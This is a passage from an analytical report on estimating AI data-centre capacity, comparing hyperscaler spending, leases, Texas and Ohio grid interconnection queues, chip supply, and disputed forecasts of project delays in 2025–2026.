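If Microsoft can't serve the customers it already has, it is probably installing nearly everything it can get, so its additions over the next few quarters should be close to the most its suppliers can deliver. But an estimator can't work out that amount from the predicted end dates of the shortage. Nadella gave more useful figures in July 2026, when he said Microsoft had added another gigawatt in the quarter and was on track to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

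Amazon's forecasts moved in the same direction. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in February 2025 that constraints would begin to ease in the second half of that year, but by July 2026 he expected the shortage to last into 2027. Alphabet and Meta gave no end date that month. The head of SK Hynix expects 2027 to bring the worst shortage in the memory industry's history, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*. He knows more about the bottleneck than the cloud companies do, but he gains if customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts at high prices.

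### What a dollar of spending buys

Patel's interviewer tried to convert spending into gigawatts by dividing the four companies' forecast spending for 2026, about $600 billion at the time, by the $10–13 billion it costs to rent a gigawatt of compute for a year. The result is about 50 GW, far more than anyone expected them to add. One problem is that he divided the cost of buying equipment by a yearly rental price. If building a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, $600 billion pays for only 12 GW.

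The other problem is that companies pay for some capacity before the year it opens. Patel said that some of the money was for turbines and buildings that would be used in later years, while companies had paid for part of 2026's new capacity in 2025. Suppose each gigawatt costs $15 billion for land, buildings and power in the year before it opens, and $35 billion for equipment in the year it opens. A company that opens 2 GW this year and 4 GW next year will spend (2 × 35) + (4 × 15) = $130 billion this year. Dividing that by the total cost of $50 billion per gigawatt gives 2.6 GW, which is 30% too high. The division would give the right answer if the company opened 2 GW every year.

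Total spending can also hide a change in what a company is buying. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about half of it on short-lived assets, mainly chips and servers. A year later it spent $45.2 billion, about three quarters of it on these assets. Spending on them therefore nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while the total rose by 30%.

#### Higher memory prices

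Some of that increase went to higher prices. Contract prices for DRAM rose by 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 and by another 58–63% in the second, so they roughly tripled in six months. Bajarin distinguishes shortages that keep capacity offline, such as missing transformers, from those that mainly raise costs, such as expensive copper foil. The memory shortage now does both, so a cloud company can spend more and still install less than it planned.

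Microsoft gave the clearest measure of the effect in April, when it attributed about $25 billion, or 13%, of its planned $190 billion in spending to higher component prices. The estimate covers all components, not just memory, and may now be too low. In October, Microsoft again mentioned higher memory and storage costs but gave no new figure.

Jassy blamed memory prices for Amazon's increase from $200 billion to $220 billion. If memory prices explain the whole increase, Amazon's ratio of 1.10 for 2026 represents no extra computing capacity. Price increases will probably remain a problem in 2027, because Nvidia has told customers to expect its main AI systems to cost at least 15% more from the start of the year.

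#### From dollars to gigawatts

The calculation below converts the four companies' $730 billion for 2026 into gigawatts. It assumes that a gigawatt cost $50 billion before component prices rose, that all four companies lose the same 13% to higher prices as Microsoft, and that payments for later years inflate the result by 30%, as in the example above.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
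| Divide spending by cost | 730 ÷ 50 | 14.6 GW |
| Remove higher component prices | 730 × 0.87 ÷ 50 | 12.7 GW |
| Remove payments for later years | 12.7 ÷ 1.3 | 9.8 GW |

The two corrections lower the answer by a third. If the $50 billion already includes today's memory prices, the first correction is unnecessary and the result is 11.2 GW. Some of the money also goes to things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

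However, the total could be higher than 9.8 GW, because the calculation leaves out capacity that the companies rent. Microsoft spent $41 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about $5 billion of it on higher component prices. The remaining $36 billion converts to 0.72 GW, but Microsoft said it had added 1 GW. Ordinary rent doesn't count as capital spending, and Microsoft had probably paid for some of the buildings earlier. The 1 GW may also include general-purpose servers, which cost less than AI chips for the same power.

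Sales are also a poor check on capacity. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reports that Azure's revenue grew faster than the roughly 45% Microsoft had predicted, in the same quarter that Microsoft's capital spending fell short. Hood explained that engineers had found ways to serve more customers with existing machines, and that customers had paid more than expected for AI output. Azure's sales therefore didn't reveal the late deliveries.

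### One building, three announcements

Cipher Mining, which started out mining bitcoin, leases its 300-megawatt Black Pearl site to Amazon for about $5.5 billion over 15 years. Suppose Amazon rents all the computing power there to Anthropic, and each of the three companies announces 300 MW of new capacity. Someone adding up the announcements would count 900 MW from a site that can supply only 300 MW.

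The price of a contract can help reveal such overlaps. Amazon pays about $1.2 million a year per megawatt for a building and its power connection, without the chips. Microsoft agreed to pay IREN, another former bitcoin miner, $9.7 billion over five years for 200 MW, or $9.7 million a year per megawatt. The price is higher because IREN also supplies the chips. AI developers pay cloud companies about $10–13 million a year per megawatt, by the interviewer's figures. Two contracts of similar size in the same town may well describe the same project if one is priced at $1–2 million a year per megawatt and the other at $10 million.

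Adding landlords' capital spending to cloud companies' can also count some buildings twice. When Microsoft treats a lease like a purchase, it includes the building's value in its capital spending, although the owner has already reported the cost of construction. Only the owner reports capital spending if Microsoft treats the lease as ordinary rent. Microsoft's change in July moved about $15 billion from one treatment to the other.

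### Remarks and signed commitments

Companies have several reasons to slant what they say about capacity. Investors worry that cloud companies are overbuilding, and reports of a shortage reassure them. When an analyst asked Hood in October 2025 whether AI was a bubble, she pointed to nearly $400 billion of contracted sales and said Microsoft was still behind. She would have had little to gain from predicting spare capacity.

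Investors also dislike surprises in spending. In January 2026, an analyst told Hood that Microsoft's shares had fallen after its results partly because capital spending was growing faster than expected. A company that expects this reaction might announce a modest plan and raise it in stages as sales come in. This could explain some of the ratios above 1, though higher prices and growing demand would produce them too.

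Cloud companies also have reasons to exaggerate their plans to rivals and suppliers. A large plan may discourage a smaller rival from building, and it may persuade TSMC or a memory maker to expand. But a company that sounds desperate for chips could end up paying more for them, which gives it a reason to understate its plans. No single correction can therefore account for all of these motives.

US law does little to deter inaccurate forecasts. Investors can sue over misleading statements, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally protects a forecast if the company labels it as one and warns what could go wrong. Microsoft opens its calls with such a warning and adds that it has no duty to update its forecasts. Hood therefore took little legal risk in predicting when the shortage would end, as long as she believed it. The act doesn't protect statements about the past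 or present, such as Nadella's remark that Microsoft had added a gigawatt.

Commitments in financial statements deserve more weight than these remarks. The 1995 protection does not cover financial statements, auditors check the annual ones, and a company that has signed a lease has to pay to get out of it. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion. Meta had signed $279 billion of such leases and added about $68 billion more in July.

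Microsoft's figure can be converted very roughly into gigawatts. At the rent Amazon pays Cipher, a 15-year lease costs about $18 million a megawatt, so $329.1 billion would pay for 18 GW. Anthropic pays the data-centre owner TeraWulf about twice as much, and at that rent the same sum would pay for 9 GW. The total would be lower still if some of the leases include chips.

A commitment is much weaker evidence of when capacity will be available. According to techstock01's investment newsletter *Microsoft*, the leases begin at various dates between fiscal 2027 and 2033. Spread evenly over those seven years, they would add 1.3 to 2.6 GW a year. The owners could still finish late, as some of Microsoft's outside suppliers did in 2026.

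Warnings about risk are also weaker evidence than commitments, even when they appear in filings. In the review of 42 companies, 30 mentioned a shortage of supply or capacity, but only five, including Microsoft, did so in a filing rather than on a call. The review gives these five more weight because lawyers check the wording of filings. But lawyers also have a reason to list any risk that might materialise, because the warning protects the company if it does. Microsoft's new paragraph on power availability shows that its lawyers consider the problem worth disclosing, but not how many gigawatts a power shortage could delay.

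## Requests for grid power in Texas

A data-centre developer that wants grid power has to tell a utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs and when. These applications therefore give a place and a date for capacity that cloud companies usually describe only in totals. But developers apply for far more power than they will use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. According to ERCOT (2026), large users had asked to connect more than 438 GW to that grid by mid-2026, nearly 90% of it for data centres. EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) reports that total demand on the grid reached a record 91.1 GW that July. The data-centre requests alone are more than eight times the rough estimate of 46 GW for all the world's AI data centres.

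### Why one project files several times

In Texas, a developer whose site will use 75 MW or more applies to the utility that owns the nearby power lines, such as Oncor around Dallas. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and ERCOT reviews the studies. The developer then signs an agreement and pays for the equipment it needs. ERCOT must approve the finished site before it can draw power. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) explains that this process began as an interim measure, after a rise in requests on short timelines, and that the state's Public Utility Commission approved a permanent version in May 2025.

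A developer doesn't know at the start which utility can connect it first, or which county will object to the building, so it may apply in several places and build wherever it gets power soonest. The Energy Secretary's advisory board warned of this in 2024, and London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) calls it a cheap, low-risk strategy. Utilities also have little reason to turn speculative applicants away. Regulators usually let utilities earn a return on new lines and power plants, and other customers may have to pay for equipment that a data centre never uses.

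A modest fee does little to discourage developers from filing extra requests for power. If a gigawatt of compute rents for $10 billion a year, it earns about $1.1 million an hour, so a $100,000 fee equals about five minutes' rent. Opening the site a month sooner would bring in about $830 million, so a second application with only a 1% chance of achieving that is worth roughly $8 million in expected revenue. Running costs would take some of that, but not enough to make the fee a deterrent.

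### How ERCOT discounts the requests

ERCOT's long-term forecast starts with ordinary demand, including existing large users, and adds new projects that utilities report. For its 2025 forecast, ERCOT accepted two kinds of evidence that a project was real. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) defines a "contract" as a project with a signed agreement and a financial commitment. An "officer letter" covers a project without a signed agreement that a utility officer vouches for in writing. ERCOT couldn't ignore the second group because a 2023 state law requires planners to consider load still seeking a connection.

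Taking the utilities' figures at face value gave a peak of about 218 GW in 2031. ERCOT also published an adjusted forecast of 145 GW, which used its experience with earlier projects to make three changes:

- It assumed that every new project would start 180 days late.
- It counted data centres at 49.8% of the power they had requested, because existing ones had drawn about that much at their peak.
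- It counted projects backed only by an officer letter at 55.4%.

If the last two discounts both apply, a 1,000 MW data centre with only an officer letter counts as 1,000 × 0.498 × 0.554 = 276 MW. With a contract, it counts as 498 MW.

The table below applies the same discounts to the whole queue as it stood on June 2, 2025, using the yearly totals in White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025). The table is only an illustration, since ERCOT applied the discounts to a narrower set of projects. It treats every project as a data centre and assumes that requests arrive evenly through each year, so a six-month delay puts each total halfway between that year's figure and the previous year's.

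| End of year | Requested | After delay | If all had contracts | If all had only officer letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18.2 GW | 11.7 GW | 5.8 GW | 3.2 GW |
| 2026 | 37.2 GW | 27.7 GW | 13.8 GW | 7.6 GW |
| 2028 | 125.8 GW | 104.6 GW | 52.1 GW | 28.9 GW |
| 2030 | 156.1 GW | 150.2 GW | 74.8 GW | 41.4 GW |

The delay removes 36% of the total for 2025 but only 4% for 2030, because few new requests are due by then. For later years, nearly all the reduction comes from the other two discounts.

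lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an independent tracker of ERCOT's data, reports that 3.9 GW of large loads were operating in March 2026. That is 21% of what applicants had requested for the end of 2025, even though the count was taken three months later, and it falls between the two discounted figures in the 2025 row. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since many projects in the queue had neither a contract nor a letter.

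ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to switch on by then. For the next few months, that total is a better ceiling on grid-connected capacity than any discounted forecast, because a site can't draw grid power without approval.

Anyone converting the 49.8% into chips also needs to know how much equipment developers installed, which ERCOT doesn't need to know to plan power lines. If a developer requested 1,000 MW and installed equipment for only 500, discounting the site to 498 MW is about right. But if it installed equipment rated at 800 MW that rarely all runs at once, the same discount would miss more than a third of the site's chips.

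### Senate Bill 6 and the growth of the queue

Texas tried to discourage speculative applications with Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. Under the law, a large user has to show that it controls its site, for example by owning or leasing it, and pay at least $100,000 for the initial study. The law also calls for financial security from applicants. An applicant must disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one, but it doesn't have to disclose duplicate requests in other states.

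Requests kept growing:

| Date | Large-load requests |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW |
| June 2025 | 156 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| Start of April 2026 | over 410 GW |
| Mid-2026 | over 438 GW |

The figures for December 2024 and November 2025 come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By April, more than 87% of the requested power was for data centres.

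The queue grew 2.8-fold in the year after the law passed, but that doesn't prove the law failed. The Public Utility Commission still had to write the detailed rules, so developers didn't face all the requirements immediately. Demand for AI compute was also growing quickly, and the queue might have grown even more without the law. Still, a fee equal to five minutes' rent was unlikely to shrink the queue much.

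The dates in the table can also be misleading. lli-radar shows an increase of 172 GW in March 2026, and RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the jump past 410 GW to many requests submitted by Oncor. A sudden rise in the queue may therefore reflect when one utility submitted its requests, and someone fitting a trend to these totals would mistake that for a surge in construction plans.

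### Sorting 498 GW of requests

ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2026 showed that the raw requests were unreliable. Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026) gives a base forecast of 111 GW for 2032, which rises to 368 GW with the projects that utilities reported. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said he expected less growth than that.

ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to correct the forecast. The first used a realisation ratio, the share of planned computing loads due by March 1, 2026 that had switched on, which ERCOT could check because it had asked utilities about planned loads in 2025. The second counted projects according to how they fared in Batch Zero, a new process that studies all sufficiently advanced requests together instead of one at a time. ERCOT recommended the second,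 and the commission chose it in June.

An estimator would want both the Batch Zero figure and the realisation ratio. Batch Zero suits a grid operator that needs a definite list of projects to build lines for. The realisation ratio has an advantage for predicting AI capacity because it measures what developers did after making similar promises, whereas paperwork can show that a project is mature without showing that its owner has tenants or chips.

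In June, ERCOT (2026) expected a little over 100 GW to qualify for the study. By July 28, about twice that much was eligible. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave state legislators this preliminary breakdown:

| Status | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as "base load", which gets its full request | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, treatment undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible for a study of how much the grid can serve | 127 | 114 GW |
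| Excluded for lack of a technical model | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

The commission told ERCOT to base the adjusted forecast on the base-load group. Adding that group's 65–90 GW to the ordinary forecast of 111 GW gives a peak of about 176–201 GW in 2032, roughly half the preliminary figure. If these projects draw only 49.8% of the power they requested, the peak would be 144–156 GW. Both ranges may be slightly too high, because some of the base-load projects could already be operating and would then be counted twice.

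The study's results will be more useful for estimating a ceiling than any of these forecasts. ERCOT will allocate megawatts to each project for each year from 2028 to 2032, based on what the grid can reliably supply. These allocations will still assume that utilities finish the necessary lines on time.

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data-centre connections until the state had audited the requests for grid power. The research firm BNEF estimates that the audit could hold up 49.8 GW of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026). ERCOT issued conditional classifications on September 3, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). It planned to survey more than 400 data centres for the audit (Weber, 2026), and its target for filing the results was December 10 (Utility Dive, 2026).

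The audit could make the queue a much better source. ERCOT could ask each developer for the name of its tenant, the delivery dates of its transformers and the locations of its competing applications, then check some of the answers against suppliers' records. Anyone estimating a ceiling for Texas also has to state when they assume the pause will end.

### Ohio's queue after developers had to commit money

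AEP Ohio, a utility whose territory includes Columbus, has screened requests for power much more strictly. Its special tariff for data centres took effect on July 23, 2025. Developers already in the queue had 45 days to request and pay for a formal study, at an estimated $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to the law firm Vorys. Those that missed the deadline lost their places. After the study, the utility offered each developer a contract requiring it to pay for at least 85% of its reserved power capacity for up to 12 years, even if it used less.

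New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the size of the queue at each step:

| Step | Power requested | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Initial interest | over 30 GW | 100% |
| Formal study requests, for 36 sites | 13.0 GW | 43% |
| Projects left after contracts were offered | 5.6 GW | 19% |

The contract commits a developer to far more money than the study fee does. If reserved capacity costs $10 a month per kilowatt, a round number invented for illustration, then paying for 85% of a gigawatt for 12 years costs about $1.2 billion. A developer with five duplicate applications could easily afford five studies but would be reckless to sign five such contracts.

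More than half of the original requests disappeared at the first step, when developers had to pay only for a study. Some developers probably dropped out at the deadline because they had no serious project, and others because they could already see the contract they would have to sign next. Fewer applicants would drop out over the same fee in a state where no large commitment followed it.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes how much credit the tariff deserves. It says AEP's original figure was inflated and the utility is only now admitting the real demand, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If that is right, the 19% partly reflects how loosely AEP first counted demand, and it would be a poor guide to other queues, even those with identical tariffs.

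The lower figure also doesn't measure lost AI capacity, because some applicants may have moved their projects to states that asked for less money. Ohio's queue could therefore shrink while the country built just as many data centres. Applying Ohio's 19% to the Texas queue would give 82 GW, which is within the 65–90 GW that ERCOT might treat as base load. But Texas has different rules and a different mix of applicants, so the match may be a coincidence.

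### Are there enough chips to fill the data centres?

Power forecasts can also be checked against projected chip production, as London Economics did in July 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that has fought utilities' plans for new gas plants. The firm added up data-centre forecasts from American grid operators and utilities, then converted the total into a number of chips using an estimate of how much power each AI chip needs. It then projected world chip production from the industry's expected growth.

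According to London Economics International's *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025), forecasts of US data center energy demand for 2025 to 2030 would have required 90% of the world's additional chip supply, even though they covered only 77% of the American power market. The United States accounted for less than half of chip demand. If it could get half of the additional chips, it could fill about 56% of the planned capacity (50 ÷ 90).

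Later that year, Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) reached a milder conclusion by comparing utilities' forecasts with those of market analysts. Utilities expected peak demand to grow by 166 GW in five years, with about 55% of the growth, or 91 GW, coming from data centres. Grid Strategies judged the data-centre figure to be roughly 25 GW too high, which would leave 66 GW, or 73% of the utilities' data-centre forecast.

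Chip production has since grown enough to weaken London Economics' argument. The chips sold in 2025 need up to about 20 GW. If AI computing power sold in 2026 grows 2.5-fold, in line with the recent trend, and chips become 1.35 times as efficient, the new chips will need about 37 GW (20 × 2.5 ÷ 1.35). Even if production then stopped growing, the chips sold from 2026 to 2030 would need about 185 GW. Half of those chips would need about 93 GW, just enough to account for all 91 GW in the utilities' forecasts.

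London Economics probably underestimated supply because it relied on growth in the wider chip industry, and AI chip output grew much faster. However, its conclusion could still be right. Cloud companies will install some new chips in existing buildings as they retire old ones, which leaves fewer for new sites. Memory could also stay scarce enough to keep production below 37 GW a year.

Chip supply still rules out the raw numbers for Texas. ERCOT's preliminary forecast included about 256 GW of new large and medium loads by 2032. If data centres make up nine tenths of that, they would need 231 GW. If chip production starts at 37 GW in 2026 and grows by 20% a year, the world would make about 441 GW of chips from 2027 to 2032, and Texas would need more than half of them. Faster growth would lower that share, but developers with similar plans in many other places would need chips from the same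 supply.

### Demand that the discounts miss

Discounting the requests too heavily would make an estimated upper limit too low. ERCOT's past projects included many bitcoin mines and smaller data centres, so they may be a poor guide to a gigawatt site that a hyperscaler has already leased. A developer with a tenant waiting for chips has a strong incentive to finish on time and use all the power it can get.

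Total demand doesn't yet suggest that ERCOT has made this mistake. Mey (2026), writing for the EIA, reports that average load in one week of August was 10% above the highest week of summer 2025. But the weather was hot, and July's record of 91.1 GW was still 7% below the 98.1 GW that ERCOT had forecast for 2026 before adding the new projects reported by utilities. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) forecasts a peak of 120 GW in 2030, far below ERCOT's preliminary figure of 278 GW for 2029.

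These totals omit data centres that generate their own power without connecting to the grid. ERCOT says such sites generally fall outside its process, though they may have to register with the commission. If a developer gave up on the grid and installed gas turbines, its project would leave the queue and look like a failed one in ERCOT's records, even if the data centre opened. If many developers do this, a realisation ratio based on grid connections will understate how much AI capacity gets built.

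Other sites use both grid power and turbines. Suppose the grid can connect 10 GW of data centres by the end of 2028 and developers can install 6 GW of turbines by then, including 2 GW at sites that also get a full grid connection. The power stage then allows 14 GW, because the 2 GW of overlap should be counted only once. Adding the two totals would give 16 GW, and counting only the grid would give 10 GW. Timing also matters, because a site due for a grid connection in 2029 may have been running on turbines since 2027.

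An estimator can fill part of this gap by asking turbine makers how many they will deliver to data centres each year, and by checking air-pollution permits and gas connections. Satellite images also help, because they show buildings and cooling equipment regardless of the power source.

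## Data centres promised for 2025 and 2026, and what was built

A large data centre is hard to hide, so outsiders can check developers' promises within a year or two. In 2026, companies that sell such checks disagreed publicly about how much of the capacity due that year would open on time. The disagreement matters for estimating a ceiling on AI compute supply, because even a correct delay rate gives the wrong ceiling if the list of projects is incomplete.

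### Sightline's forecast and how it spread

The dispute began in February with Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects. Its analyst Olivia Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, counted 777 data centres of more than 50 MW that developers worldwide had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Wang concluded that 30–50% of the year's capacity could be late, partly because 26% had been delayed in 2025.

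This forecast assumes fewer delays than the construction figures behind it suggest. If none of the 11 GW had been started by late February, and all of it needed at least 12 months, 69% of the year's capacity would be late. At a delay rate of 30–50%, 8 to 11 GW would open, including 3 to 6 GW at sites that looked idle. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline thought this would take "dramatic acceleration". Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record, so even at a 50% delay rate, a third more capacity would open in 2026 than in 2025.

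On April 1, Bloomberg reported Sightline's figures for the United States alone. Wilkins, in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, gives them as 12 GW due in 2026, with a third under construction, which works out to 4 GW. The 5 GW often quoted beside the 12 GW comes from the worldwide count, although Latitude Media reports that most of it was in the United States. TechSpot mistakenly presented the worldwide 16 GW as the US figure.

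The claim grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that nearly half of the year's projects were expected to be delayed or cancelled. Tom's Hardware's headline, *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, presented this as having already happened, though the article described a projection. By then, Sightline had found only nine cancellations in its whole database. In late July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) still gave 5 GW as the amount "currently" under construction, five months after Sightline first published that figure. In October, KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) was still repeating the claim that nearly half of all planned projects were delayed or cancelled.

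Other forecasts also give a figure of one half, but for capacity that is never built. *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, by Zou and Taylor, the founders of Currence (called Sightline until June), estimates that developers will never build roughly half of the capacity they have announced in the United States. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) describes a similarly pessimistic study by the Uptime Institute. Neither estimate gives a delay rate for 2026, since a project announced for 2031 can fail without affecting the 2026 total.

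### SemiAnalysis's reply

SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's research firm, published a rebuttal in June, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline had missed a great deal of construction. They estimate from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers together had more than 5 GW under construction, counting only sites the companies were building for themselves.

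They also argue that Sightline's list included projects that were never likely to open in 2026. One developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. At the Cloudburst site in San Marcos, Texas, only 50 MW of a planned 1.2 GW was due in 2026, yet some public estimates counted all 1.2 GW. SemiAnalysis expects such early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later. These examples show how a list of announcements can overstate how much capacity will open in a given year, but they don't prove that Sightline's list contained the same mistakes.

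The complaint about missing construction has good independent support. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that 8.5 GW opened in the United States in 2025, well above Sightline's total for the whole world. Sightline leaves out sites of 50 MW or less, which explains some of the gap. It also leaves out projects announced before 2024, some of which were probably still opening in 2025 and 2026, since Knuhtsen and colleagues say a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to opening.

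Projects missing from a list distort both the delay rate and the total. Suppose half of the 12 GW on a list is late, while another 9 GW that the list omits opens on time. Then 15 GW opens on time, and only 29% of the full 21 GW is late. Someone who used the list's 12 GW as a ceiling would be 3 GW too low, even though the delay rate was correct for the listed projects.

Sightline's approach is still useful for forecasting from announcements, because it measures how often developers keep their announced dates. SemiAnalysis removes doubtful projects before it forecasts, so applying Sightline's delay rate to SemiAnalysis's total would discount for the same failures twice.

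#### What the vendors' records are worth

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 5,000 sites, to investors and technology companies. Knuhtsen and colleagues defend the model by pointing out that over six months its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites in North America, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. A forecast can be stable because it is right or because the forecaster is slow to notice delays. Sightline also had a commercial interest. It used its forecast (Sightline Climate, 2026) to launch a newsletter in March, and it launched a data-centre product in June under the name Currence.

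SemiAnalysis also declared a forecast successful too early. In June it wrote that it had "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. The forecast matched CoreWeave's guidance, but the deadline was still more than six months away.

CoreWeave's later results are encouraging but not conclusive. Third-quarter revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion (Global Data Center Hub, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, 2026), and the company raised its full-year guidance (Wheatley, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, 2026). But revenue also depends on prices and on when contracts begin, so the test is how much power is active on December 31. Even if CoreWeave reaches 1.7 GW, an estimator would have learned nothing new from a forecast that matched the company's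 guidance. SemiAnalysis's warning about another CoreWeave site, in Denton, is better evidence of forecasting skill because it contradicted what the builder was telling investors.

### Three delayed projects

#### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, a cloud company, is getting a 300 MW campus in New Jersey from a developer called DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne planned to deliver 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared these dates with satellite images:

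| Capacity | Promised | Delivered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | about October 2025 | 3 months |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months |

In mid-December, about 25 MW of the 100 MW promised for the end of the month was running, a realisation ratio of 0.25. The first two deliveries were only three to five months late, but the ratio makes the project look like a near failure because the schedule called for capacity to double in the last quarter. When capacity is growing this fast, an estimator should record delays in months as well as the ratio on one date.

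Some suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took much longer than putting up the walls. In September, an executive on the project still said that the whole 50 MW building was about to be ready. Satellite images from that month show workers installing only the first chillers on the roof, enough for 25 MW. Chillers cool the fluid that carries heat away from the servers. Asking him for a completion date would have misled an interviewer, but asking how many chillers were in place would have revealed that half were missing.

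#### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific builds and runs data centres for CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas. In late 2024, it planned to start delivering capacity to CoreWeave by the middle of 2025. In its next results, it added 70 MW to the plans for Denton, reported problems with permits and a redesign for Nvidia's newer servers, and promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025, which may include sites other than Denton. By the summer, it was also blaming weather and construction problems.

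An image taken on October 29, 2025 shows several buildings in Denton without chillers. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the 250 MW target, and warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its results. Late that year, The Information also described the project as troubled. The image is good evidence that those buildings could not run at full power by December, but it doesn't show how much of the 250 MW was late.

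#### Oracle in New Mexico

Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County is part of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners. On June 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who relied mainly on public filings, expect no power there until 2029.

The developers planned to run the campus on gas turbines at two on-site power plants. Under federal rules, a plant that can emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year needs a much stricter permit. The applications put the two plants at 248.90 and 249.97 tons, but the state environment department calculated that they could emit up to 521 and 388. In March 2026, after about 7,155 comments, the department postponed its decision by three months and ordered a public hearing. The developers withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to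 use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

Fuel cells still need gas, and the pipeline also had problems. The contract required it to be in service by August 15, 2026. In March, New Mexico's land office refused to let it cross state land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected because the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. The developers didn't get that approval by the May deadline, so the project lost its place in the fast approval process and the commission began a full review. The pipeline company said under oath that it had no workable alternative route.

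These filings leave little doubt that the pipeline missed its August date. They are weaker evidence for the 2029 date, which depends on how long the review takes and whether Oracle finds another source of power. Oracle may also have known in June of a workaround that it had not yet disclosed in any filing.

### What outsiders can check

The three cases rest on records that anyone with enough time or money could obtain. Each kind leaves something out:

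| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Building and air permits | what the developer may build, and how many turbines it wants | whether it has money, a tenant or equipment |
| Gas and grid filings | how much power a site could get, and the earliest date | whether the building will be ready |
| Equipment orders | that a buyer has paid for a place in the queue | when the equipment will be working |
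| Satellite images | cleared land, walls, turbines and chillers | whether chips are installed and running |

A filing can show a project's size even if its owner doesn't disclose it. The New Mexico pipeline was to carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, or 400 billion British thermal units (Btu). If the fuel cells need 7,000 Btu for each kilowatt-hour, a round number for illustration, that gas would generate about 2.4 GW. But proposals for gas plants are a poor guide to what developers will build. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) cites a count by the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor of 189 GW of gas power planned for data-centre sites, about double the figure six months earlier. The count's author says it is nearly impossible to guess which proposals are real.

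Equipment orders are harder to fake. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10–15% in advance. But in September, SemiAnalysis warned of "substantial execution risk" even after a developer places a firm order.

Chillers are most useful for setting an upper limit on the power a building's chips can use. A building that relies on roof chillers and has enough for 25 MW can't run 50 MW of chips for long. But a building with every chiller in place may still be waiting for chips, networking or a final safety check. Company announcements about milestones can also be unclear. When the developer Crusoe announced in late 2025 that it had "topped off" the eighth building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, The Information explained that this meant only that the structural frame was up.

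To learn whether chips are running, an outsider needs data on the site's electricity use or a statement from the operator or its customer, but electricity use doesn't show which chips are installed.

Trackers who use satellite images sometimes agree. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* identifies turbines and nearly finished sites from images, and forecasts that American data centres with their own power will reach 3 GW by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis forecast about the same total in September. Turbines are probably easier to count than data centres in general, because they stand outdoors and relatively few sites have them.

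### How much opened in 2026

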